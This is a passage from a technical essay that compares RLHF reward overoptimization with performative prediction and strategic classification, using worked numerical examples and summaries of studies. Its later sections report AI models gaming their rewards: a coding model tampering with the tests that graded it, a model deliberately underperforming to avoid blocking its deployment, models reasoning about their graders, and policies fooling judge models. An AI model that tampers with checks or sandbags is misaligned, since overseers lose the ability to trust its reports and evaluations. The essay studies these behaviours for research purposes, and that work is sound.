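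*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) states the requirement as ε < γ/β. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance between any two predictors by a constant factor, so retraining converges to the same predictor from any starting point. If one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and optimal predictors are close together when the conditions hold and the loss doesn't change too abruptly with the data.

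The theory doesn't depend on why the data change. As Podimata observes, it assumes a smooth response, whereas strategic classification models people's payoffs. The theory is therefore easier to apply to a policy that may have no aims of its own.

### Refitting the line

In the one-feature example, the policy responds to a line with slope s by moving the mean of φ to s/λ. The developer then fits a new line to the true rewards of the policy's latest responses. Around a mean of m, the true reward φ − 0.125φ² has an average slope of 1 − 0.25m, so

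next slope = 1 − (0.25/λ) × current slope

The developer starts with the slope of 1 from the reference responses, and the policy starts from the reference policy in every round.

| Round | Slope, λ = 0.5 | True gain | Slope, λ = 0.1 | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | −1.5 | −43 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 4.75 | −235 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.05 | −10.9 | −1,587 |
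| Long run | 0.667 | 1.11 | none | none |

At λ = 0.1, the first policy explains far too much. Its responses show that less explanation would be better, so the second line slopes downward, and the next policy explains far too little. Each correction is larger than the last, and the slopes converge only if λ is above 0.25. For a true reward of aφ − bφ², this threshold is 2b, which is also the threshold above which the KL penalty guaranteed a bounded loss.

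At λ = 0.5 the slopes converge, but the true gain is lower than it was after one round. The stable policy's mean maximizes the true reward minus the KL penalty, which is a sensible target if the developer wants to stay near the reference for its own sake. If the developer only cares about true reward, a slope of 2 would be better, because it would move the mean to 4 and give the maximum gain of 2.

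That slope would predict very badly, because more explanation adds nothing around φ = 4. If the loss is squared prediction error, the stable slope of 0.667 is also performatively optimal here. Its lower true gain therefore comes from choosing the reward model for its accuracy instead of for the responses it produces. Shavit and colleagues draw the same distinction between prediction risk and agent outcomes.

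Lowering λ improves the stable point. At λ = 0.1, a slope of 0.286 would be stable, with a true gain of 1.84, but refitting on the newest data moves the slope away from that value.

Keeping old data dampens the swings. If the developer fits the second line to equal numbers of reference responses and responses from the first policy, its slope is −0.25 instead of −1.5. The next policy then loses 3.3 instead of 43. If the developer keeps adding equal batches, the next three slopes all lie between −0.05 and 0. The policy is then almost back at the reference, because the extreme responses from the first round still strongly influence the line.

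A reward model that could also fit a squared term would recover the true reward from any of these datasets, so retraining would not change it. The swings occur because a straight line can match the curve only near the responses used to fit it.

### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from human feedback. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the comparisons. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a reward model with 70 million parameters and optimized the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran every configuration with eight random seeds, except one that they ran with four.

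Retraining helped considerably. The gold reward of first-round policies fell below zero beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, but that of fourth-round policies stayed positive with every way of combining the data. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, though the gains flattened after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two rewards, because the averages can be similar even when the rewards differ on the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high divergence.

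They compared three ways to use the data. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest comparisons did worse, as did sampling from all rounds while keeping the dataset the same size. Sampling was only slightly better than using the newest data alone, even though it included old responses, so most of pooling's advantage seems to come from having up to four times as many comparisons. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data reduces overoptimization. The one-feature example has unlimited noiseless data, so pooling can help there only by covering a wider range of responses.

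Reward models from earlier rounds were less useful. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their parameters, did about as well as using the newest one. With 160 million parameters per reward model, using the mean or the lowest score worked substantially better, and by the fourth round both came close to the results of pooling. The reward models in these ensembles had trained on responses from different policies, whereas those in the single-round ensembles discussed earlier had trained on the same data.

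Starting each round from the reference policy was the most robust choice. When each round started from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of the previous policy's parameters and the parameters it had started from gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly still didn't recover.

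The opposite choice works better in the one-feature example. If each round starts from the previous policy and measures divergence from it, the mean at λ = 0.5 goes from 2 to 3 to 3.5 and approaches 4. The true gain approaches its maximum of 2 because the penalty no longer pulls the policy back to the original reference. But the spread of φ never changes, so the example leaves out a problem that Wolf and colleagues observed. Long optimization reduced their policy's entropy, so the policy produced less varied responses and had less to learn from.

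Returning to the reference policy also fits the theory better. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in performative prediction the data depend only on the current predictor. A policy that carries over its earlier training breaks this assumption, because its responses depend on the whole series of reward models.

### Why the convergence theorem need not apply

Wolf and colleagues doubt that iterated RLHF satisfies the sensitivity condition. A small change in the reward model can lead proximal policy optimization to a very different policy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

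In the one-feature example, changing the slope by one unit moves the whole distribution by 1/λ. This sensitivity is finite, but it is 10,000 at the KL weight of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used. At that weight, each refit on the newest data would multiply the slope's distance from its stable value by 2,500.

Nothing like this happened in their experiments, even when they used only the newest data. They stopped training after a fixed number of steps, which limited how far the policy could move. Their reward models could also represent much more than a straight line. When the theorem's conditions aren't met, its guarantee no longer applies, but that doesn't mean retraining will go badly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* gives a more optimistic account of the theory and reports that its 2026 results on retraining language models are in line with the stability theorems.

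### A formula for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of retraining. A single round that covers a distance d, the square root of the divergence, raises the gold reward by d(α − β ln d). They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Splitting d into k equal rounds then gives

gold gain = k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + β·d·ln k

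The benefit of retraining is therefore β·d·ln k. At a fixed total distance, going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, a third adds 0.41βd, and a fourth adds 0.29βd. Gao and colleagues note that retraining would not reduce the losses in α, such as noise in the proxy. They also expect the formula to fail if there are too many rounds or they are too short.

The diminishing benefit resembles the flattening that Wolf and colleagues saw, but the comparison is loose because, in their best configuration, the policy returned to the reference in every round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds.

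The formula also predicts a much larger gain if the developer lets the total distance grow. The gold reward then peaks at k times the single-round distance, and the peak is k times as high, so ten rounds would give ten times the gain. Because the formula assumes constant coefficients, it can't account for gains shrinking as the policy approaches a best response. In the one-feature example, when each round starts from the previous policy at λ = 0.5, the first round adds 1.5 to the true reward, the second 0.375 and the third less than 0.1.

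### The slower player leads

Retraining also makes it less clear which player leads. Hardt and colleagues assume that Jury leads in their game. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on how quickly each side adapts.

If a company leaves its spam filter in place for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, so the company is the leader. But if the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter adapts to each batch before the spammers change their emails again. Spammers then do best by choosing emails that will lead the retrained filter to treat them favorably, which makes the spammers the leaders. Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-sharing drivers who switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares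 and then returned.

Following can be better for both sides. In one of their examples, a decision-maker predicts an outcome from people's features, and people can shift those features by a limited amount to raise the prediction. Suppose there is one feature, no noise and a true coefficient of 1, and people can shift the feature by up to 2.

| | Decision-maker leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.2 | 0.5 |
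| Shift in the feature | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in the average prediction | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Decision-maker's loss | 0.4 | 0.25 |

A decision-maker who moves first expects the largest possible shift and gives the feature little weight. When people move first, they shift the feature less, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker reduce the weight further. This result depends on the prediction formula having no constant term. With a constant, the decision-maker could subtract the shift, which is the same for everyone, and predict perfectly.

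Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, where neither side does worse when people lead. In simulations, both sides did strictly better in some settings, and the order made no difference in others, such as when people could shift their features only a little.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays the same for thousands of policy updates. The developer is therefore the slower player and could lead, but being slower isn't enough to get the leader's advantage. In Zrnic and colleagues' setup, the slow decision-maker tries slightly different models, waits for people to respond to each one and moves toward those with lower losses. A developer who only refits the reward model to the latest data never compares models in this way, and at best reaches a stable point.

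### A policy that anticipates retraining

If the developer instead retrains the reward model almost to convergence between policy updates, the policy becomes the slower player. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study this order in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, where the policy leads and the reward model follows by fitting the policy's responses.

A response then affects the policy's payoff in two ways. It earns a score from the current reward model, and it becomes training data that changes later scores. Gauthier and colleagues differentiate the policy's payoff through the retraining step and show that a policy with foresight would maximize

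effective reward = proxy reward + steering term

The steering term measures how much the average score of the policy's responses would rise after retraining if a given response had more weight in the training data. It comes from influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how a fitted model depends on each data point.

Standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimization omit the steering term and treat the current reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The policy exploits responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model does not correct this.

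They give two explanations for the failure that don't quite agree. In the first, training on exploitative responses reinforces the reward model's errors. In the second, retraining corrects each error, but the policy has already moved to responses that the new reward model also misjudges. The second is more plausible when the labels are accurate, because training on an overrated response should lower its score. It also matches the example at λ = 0.1, where every new line corrects the last error and creates another.

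Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximate steering term to the policy's objective. For a reward model trained on squared error, the simplest version is

correction = −(proxy reward − true reward) × sensitivity

The sensitivity measures how strongly training on a response changes its score. The correction penalizes responses the reward model overrates and favors those it underrates. Since the true reward is normally unknown, Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" version that uses the last two reward models. A score that fell during the latest retraining was probably too high before, and the lookahead version treats it as still somewhat too high.

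### Tests of the correction

One experiment used a small neural network as the reward model and a true reward with a single peak in ten dimensions. The policy approached the peak and then drifted away under standard retraining, but it reached the peak with the correction based on true rewards.

Simpler changes also worked. Enlarging the network's layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Training on every response collected so far also brought the standard method close to the peak, but keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably prevent the collapse. The collapse in this experiment therefore depends heavily on the reward model being too simple or having too little data from earlier policies. The same two weaknesses cause the swings in the one-feature example.

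The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight short responses to a prompt. The algorithm chose one, using either the proxy reward alone or the proxy reward plus a correction, and trained the policy to make that response more likely. The resulting policies then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and another language model compared their answers.

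| Correction | Wins against standard | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the simulated rater | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

If ties count as half a win, the rates are 61.3% and 52.5%. The method with the larger gain uses the simulated rater to choose among responses, while the standard method uses only the proxy, so the comparison is unfair. The lookahead version doesn't use the rater this way, and its advantage is barely significant (p = 0.029 in a one-sided test). Each method had just one training run, so the test measures variation between questions but not between runs.

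The simulated rater is a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it prefers responses to which it assigns high probability. Correcting toward its preferences could therefore improve truthfulness just by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of foresight.

The derivation also assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption 81 times during a run of the small-network experiment, and it failed every time. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula, but without convexity the full formula may not describe how the reward model responds to retraining.

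### When foresight helps

Other work treats farsighted agents as a threat to learning. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a leader who learns what an agent wants by watching its choices. The agent may accept a worse outcome today to mislead the leader and do better later. For example, a buyer who values an item at $10 might refuse to pay $8 so that the seller lowers the price to $5.

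Their remedy is for the leader to learn more slowly. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent values each round at γ times the one before, and the leader waits D rounds before using what it sees. The agent then has no reason to sacrifice more than γ^D/(1 − γ) in any round. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds reduces this limit to about 0.1. The leader has to tolerate some misleading choices, but Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues prove that it can still approach the best achievable result, including in strategic classification.

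Foresight has a different effect in Gauthier and colleagues' model because of where the labels come from. The buyer's choices are the seller's only evidence about what the buyer will pay, so the buyer can hide that information. A policy determines which responses the developer sees, but a separate rater judges their quality. If the policy produces overrated responses, the rater marks them down and the next reward model gives them lower scores.

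In the one-feature example, a line fitted to the policy's responses gives them an average score equal to their average true reward. A policy optimized to account for this refit therefore can't gain from an average overestimate, so its payoff is the true reward minus the KL penalty. At λ = 0.1, its best mean is 2.86, which gives a true gain of 1.84. The policy reaches this stable point without the swings that occurred when refitting on the newest data, which failed to reach it.

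However, comparisons between the policy's own responses don't determine the average score. Suppose the developer shifts each new line so that the reference policy averages zero. The payoff from a mean of m is then m(1 − 0.25m) minus the penalty. The policy does best at a mean of 1.67, where the true gain is only 1.32. It holds back, as the people in the regression example did, because a higher mean would reduce the weight the reward model gives to explanation. Gauthier and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each response with one from a frozen model, which helps to determine the level of the scores.

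Foresight also can't correct mistakes in the labels. If raters consistently prefer confident errors to hesitant truths, retraining keeps the scores for those errors high, and a policy that anticipates retraining has an incentive to produce them. Slower learning would not help either, and it would weaken useful restraint along with the harmful kind. In all these calculations, the foresight comes from a term the developer adds to the objective. A model that reasoned about its own training might anticipate retraining in pursuit of some other goal.

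## Whether a trained policy behaves like a strategic agent

Calling a policy strategic can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

- As-if best response: training produces the policy that a best responder would have chosen. Nothing in the policy has to represent the reward model.
- Evaluator awareness: the model represents what is grading it and chooses its answers accordingly.
- Training awareness: the model also considers how its answers will change it, or later models, through training.

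Suppose a model pads its answers. Under as-if best response, it pads because training made padded answers more likely. An evaluator-aware model pads because it infers that the grader favors length, and it would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A training-aware model might pad to keep training from changing something else about it.

| Prediction | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The proxy reward rises while the gold reward peaks and falls | As-if best response, or selection alone |
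| Fixing one flaw in the reward model moves the policy to another | As-if best response |
| Changing the model's beliefs about the grader changes its answers, although the rewards stay the same | Evaluator awareness |
| The model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is grading it | Evaluator awareness |
| The model gives up reward now to influence later training | Training awareness, or a steering term that the developer adds |

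In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish feature-level exploitation, such as padding, from evaluator-level exploitation, in which the policy treats the judge as something to manipulate. They expect more capable policies to progress from the first to the second. However, outputs alone rarely show which is happening, because a padded answer looks the same in both cases.

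### What perfect best response gets wrong about people

In economics, microfoundations are assumptions about individual behavior that support predictions about a whole population. The usual assumption in strategic classification is that each person knows the classifier and responds to it perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that this assumption poorly describes people facing an accept-or-reject rule.

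Everyone who responds perfectly moves exactly to the cutoff, so the data should show a cluster there and a gap just below. A 2003 dataset of credit scores shows neither at 620, the cutoff lenders commonly used for prime-rate loans. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that this could have other causes, such as lenders using different cutoffs.

Assuming that everyone responds perfectly also makes stability fragile. In a simple setting with one feature, retraining leaves some classifier unchanged if everyone responds perfectly or if nobody responds at all. With any mix of the two, no such classifier exists and retraining oscillates. Finally, within a broad class of models of behavior, the best rule against perfect responders imposes the highest social burden on qualified people.

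Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy response model, in which each person best responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. The errors are independent, so the population's response changes smoothly with the classifier. Stable classifiers then exist even if some people never respond, and the best classifier is less harsh than it would be without the errors.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to RLHF. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that the jump in payoff at a cutoff doesn't arise in regression, and a reward model's score resembles a regression. The KL penalty also spreads out the policy's answers, as in logit choice. Stability is less fragile too. In the one-feature example at λ = 0.5, repeated refitting settles at a slope of 0.667, and it still settles, at 0.70, if a tenth of the data always comes from the unchanged reference policy.

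*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models agents with psychological biases, who weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against personal reference points and misjudge probabilities. A classifier designed for agents who respond perfectly can then fail through over-defense, if it guards against changes that people never make, or under-defense, if people change more than it allows for. In the example with 200 homes, if no family buys books, the cutoff of 149 books is over-defense. It wrongly rejects 49 homes, whereas the cutoff of 100 would make no mistakes.

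Over-defense can happen in RLHF without any psychological cause. In the one-feature example at λ = 0.1, cutting the slope from 1 to 0.4 raises the true gain from −2.5 to 2 if the policy reaches its exact best response. But if training stops halfway to the best response, the same cut lowers the true gain from 1.875 to 1.5.

### How training departs from a best response

In strategic classification, each agent makes its own choice, such as a family deciding whether to buy books, but a policy uses one set of parameters to answer every prompt. A habit that raises the score on most prompts can therefore spread to prompts where it lowers the score. Suppose that writing a list raises the score by 1 point on 80% of prompts and lowers it by 2 points on the rest. An agent that chose separately for each prompt would write lists only where they help and gain 0.8 points on average, while a policy that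 had to adopt one habit for all prompts would always write lists and gain 0.4.

Errors also behave differently, because they average out across a population but not within a single policy. Suppose each person in a large population misjudges the slope in the one-feature example by 10%, half upward and half downward. At λ = 0.1, the average true gain is −2.6, close to the −2.5 of a perfect response. If a single policy makes the same mistake in all its answers, the true gain is either −4.1 or −1.1, depending on the direction. These two values also average −2.6, but a developer who trains only one policy gets one or the other.

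The training algorithm may also maximize something other than the average score. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trains small models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to proximal policy optimization. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers score 0 and half score 1, the adjusted scores are −1 and 1, the same as if the original scores were 0 and 0.01. A trivial difference on one prompt can therefore influence training as much as a large difference on another. Scoring answers relative to their group is perhaps the closest that a policy comes to having the reference points of Lv and colleagues.

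Training also depends on which answers the policy happens to sample. In 150 steps, one of Wang's policies received scores for 9,600 answers. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 10 and everything else 0. At λ = 0.5, the exact best response gives this kind of answer 99.8% of the time. But 9,600 draws from the reference policy have only a 1% chance of including it.

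Training is more likely to reach the answer that the theory predicts if similar but less extreme answers also score well, because each training step then makes the next one easier to find. If the answers in between score badly, training may stop at a local optimum and never get there. The theory can therefore overstate the harm from a flawed reward model, or fail to predict an exploit that training reaches only late.

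Wang and Huang suggest using a standard method from economics to test whether a trained policy behaves as if it were a strategic agent. The method checks whether an agent's choices under different prices and budgets could all come from maximizing one objective.

RLHF allows a simple version of this test. A developer trains two policies from the same reference policy, with the same λ, against two different reward models, then scores each policy with the other's reward model. This swap leaves the total KL penalty unchanged, so if it raises the sum of the proxy rewards, at least one policy is not an exact best response. Passing the test wouldn't show that either policy represents its evaluator.

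### Is a reward model public if training can query it?

Hardt and colleagues assume that the classifier is public partly because outsiders can often learn about a secret rule from its decisions. In Germany, for example, volunteers donated data to help reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) studies people who don't know the classifier they face. Each person sees a sample of other people's features and the classifier's decisions about them, estimates the classifier, and best responds to that estimate. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when people respond to their estimates minus its error rate when they respond to the actual rule.

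Small errors in the estimate can cause many misclassifications. When the 200 families know that the cutoff is 149 books, Jury makes no mistakes. If they believe it is 148, their estimate and the real rule classify only one home differently. But families with 99 to 147 books buy just enough to reach 148, and Jury rejects them all. Counting the home that already had 148 books, Jury wrongly rejects 49 qualified homes, so the price of opacity is 24.5 percentage points. If the families believe the cutoff is 150, Jury makes just one mistake.

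Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a classifier secret can only change a person's outcome from acceptance to rejection. Secrecy can still reduce the classifier's error, making the "price of opacity" negative, if enough of those people are unqualified. In experiments with loan data, secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who have less information to learn from.

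*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds a similar disadvantage when a decision-maker keeps changing the classifier. People can't see the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of past versions. This can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ = 0.9. A higher γ gives more weight to old classifiers.

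In the book example, secrecy is harmful because families cluster at what they believe is the cutoff. Training a policy on a score gives it no incentive to cluster this way. In the one-feature example at λ = 0.25, a policy based on a 1% overestimate of the slope moves the mean of φ to 4.04 instead of 4, but its true gain stays within 0.001 of the maximum.

The optimizer's position most resembles a setting from earlier work that *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) reviews, in which people see past features and scores but not the rule. The optimizer also has the advantages of getting scores for the policy's own answers and getting a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had a judge compare about 177,000 answers during a typical run of 460 steps.

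People with limited information do much worse. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya where participants earned a reward if an app classified them as high earners. Those who saw the rule's coefficients tended to change their features in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts, while those who did not see them often failed to get the direction right.

A reward model is therefore effectively public only near the answers that the policy samples. This region moves as the policy changes, so training can gradually reveal a flaw that the reference policy would almost never have found. Keeping the reward model's parameters secret gives little protection against flaws near the answers sampled during training, but a flaw far from all of them may go unexploited for the whole run.

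### Do larger policies game more?

The exact best response depends only on the reference policy, the proxy reward and λ, so an agent's capability matters only if it changes one of these or how close training gets to the optimum. A more capable agent may find more ways to game its evaluator, but it may also find honest improvement easier. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a student who becomes twice as good at both studying and cheating has no more reason to cheat than before.

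Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Contrary to their expectations, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. This held with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy also had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps.

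They suggest an explanation based on Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading. A larger policy may only be a better model of the human demonstrations, so it provides a better prior without changing how the reward updates it. The best-response formula likewise gives two reference policies the same curve of gold gains if they have the same distribution of proxy scores and the same average gold reward (relative to their starting level) at each score.

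Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, so they could also have missed a gradual trend, or a threshold above 6 billion parameters. They cite earlier work on reinforcement learning that found sudden changes in behavior in some settings.

Raychev and colleagues tested policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on creative writing. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, and the proxy was a 4-billion-parameter judge. When the proxy reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy's gold rating peaked highest and earliest, at around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. When the proxy gave only a verdict, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings.

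The early peak would make sense if larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues don't identify a mechanism. They also measured time in training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The gold judge may also have missed some overoptimization, since in one run with a verdict-only proxy, 94% of the stories at the gold peak began with the same line.

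Wang's experiments give less support to the idea that larger policies game more. They used grade-school math problems, and the reward came from language models that judged whether each answer was correct without seeing the solution. The table shows the rise in the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers as a percentage of the largest possible rise, from its starting level to 100%.

| Judge | Steps to 30%, 0.5B policy | Steps to 30%, 1.5B policy | Late in training, 0.5B | Late in training, 1.5B |
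|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 17 | 23 | 82% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19 | 34 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 49 | 45 | 37% | 41% |

The larger policy took longer to fool three of the four judges. Against the strongest judge, the larger policy reached 30% slightly sooner and 50% much sooner, but most runs of the smaller policy never reached 50%. Each combination had only two to four runs, and Wang concludes that the effect of policy size is mixed.

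The judge mattered more. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less (rank correlation −0.69). Size alone doesn't determine a judge's resistance. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different model families, the figure late in training ranged from 37% to 85%.

Wang's judges were prompted language models with no training on preferences. Accuracy on new problems never clearly rose under any of them, so overoptimization had no initial improvement to reverse. The results therefore concern how quickly policies exploit judge errors present from the start.

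*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that larger models hack their rewards less, but even the lowest rate was 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward design and clean data. Together, these studies fit the view that size improves both honest answers and exploits, and that the evaluator largely determines which improves more. They don't support a general rule that larger policies game their rewards more.

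### Models that reason about their graders

None of these results requires a model to reason about its evaluator. In one of Wang's examples, the judge accepts a solution that adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41, a mistake that a policy can make without any representation of the judge.

Evaluator awareness is hard to detect from behavior. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended goal act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The study addresses this by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to that of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level. The agent learned to run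 right, and only moving the coin could reveal that it had not learned to seek the coin.

Some models write about their graders while reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* that its o3 model reasoned increasingly about scoring and oversight over a portion of training that came before any safety training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In safety tests, the share of cases in which the model said it was being tested for safety rose from 2% to about 21%.

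The model did not always correctly identify what its graders rewarded. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments over the same period, even as the model reasoned more about graders. OpenAI doesn't say whether a learned reward model was involved.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses another OpenAI experiment, in which gaming was much more common. A version of o3-mini trained on coding tasks learned to tamper with the tests that graded it, and the rate of attempts approached 80%. The grader checked only whether the code passed the tests, so it was not a reward model learned from people's preferences. The model learned not to cheat when it was trained with a grader that penalized tampering.

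*The Policy Cliff* describes the cheating as a rational policy for an incomplete reward and argues that patching a reward can cause sudden shifts to subtler failures. A policy that only behaves as if it were best-responding is enough to produce sudden shifts. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and score 2.00 and 2.01. At λ = 0.001, the best-response policy gives the second answer about 22,000 times as often as the first. Lowering the second score by 0.02 reverses those odds. At λ = 1, the same change would hardly affect the odds.

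One test that OpenAI describes comes close to showing training awareness. Researchers told o3 that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment. The model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of cases before safety training and in 10.8% in the released version. OpenAI thinks the consequences for the model's deployment or abilities at least partly explain this behavior. But the researchers built those consequences into the test, so the result doesn't show that the model would consider them unprompted during real training, or that it would exploit a learned reward model.

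A training-aware model also may not be aiming for a high score, the payoff assumed in the comparison with strategic classification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between models that seek high reward on the current task, models that seek to have training reinforce each of their actions, and models that seek to be deployed whatever their reward. Under the same grader, a model that seeks deployment might choose a lower-scoring answer if it expected that answer to make deployment more likely, while a model that seeks only current reward would not.

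Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas could also fail for models that game a proxy deliberately. In the formulas, the gold reward changes smoothly with the policy's distance from the reference. If a model's answers also depend on whether it predicts they will be graded, a policy at a given distance can have one gold reward in tests and another in use. A curve fitted to test results would predict only the reward in tests.
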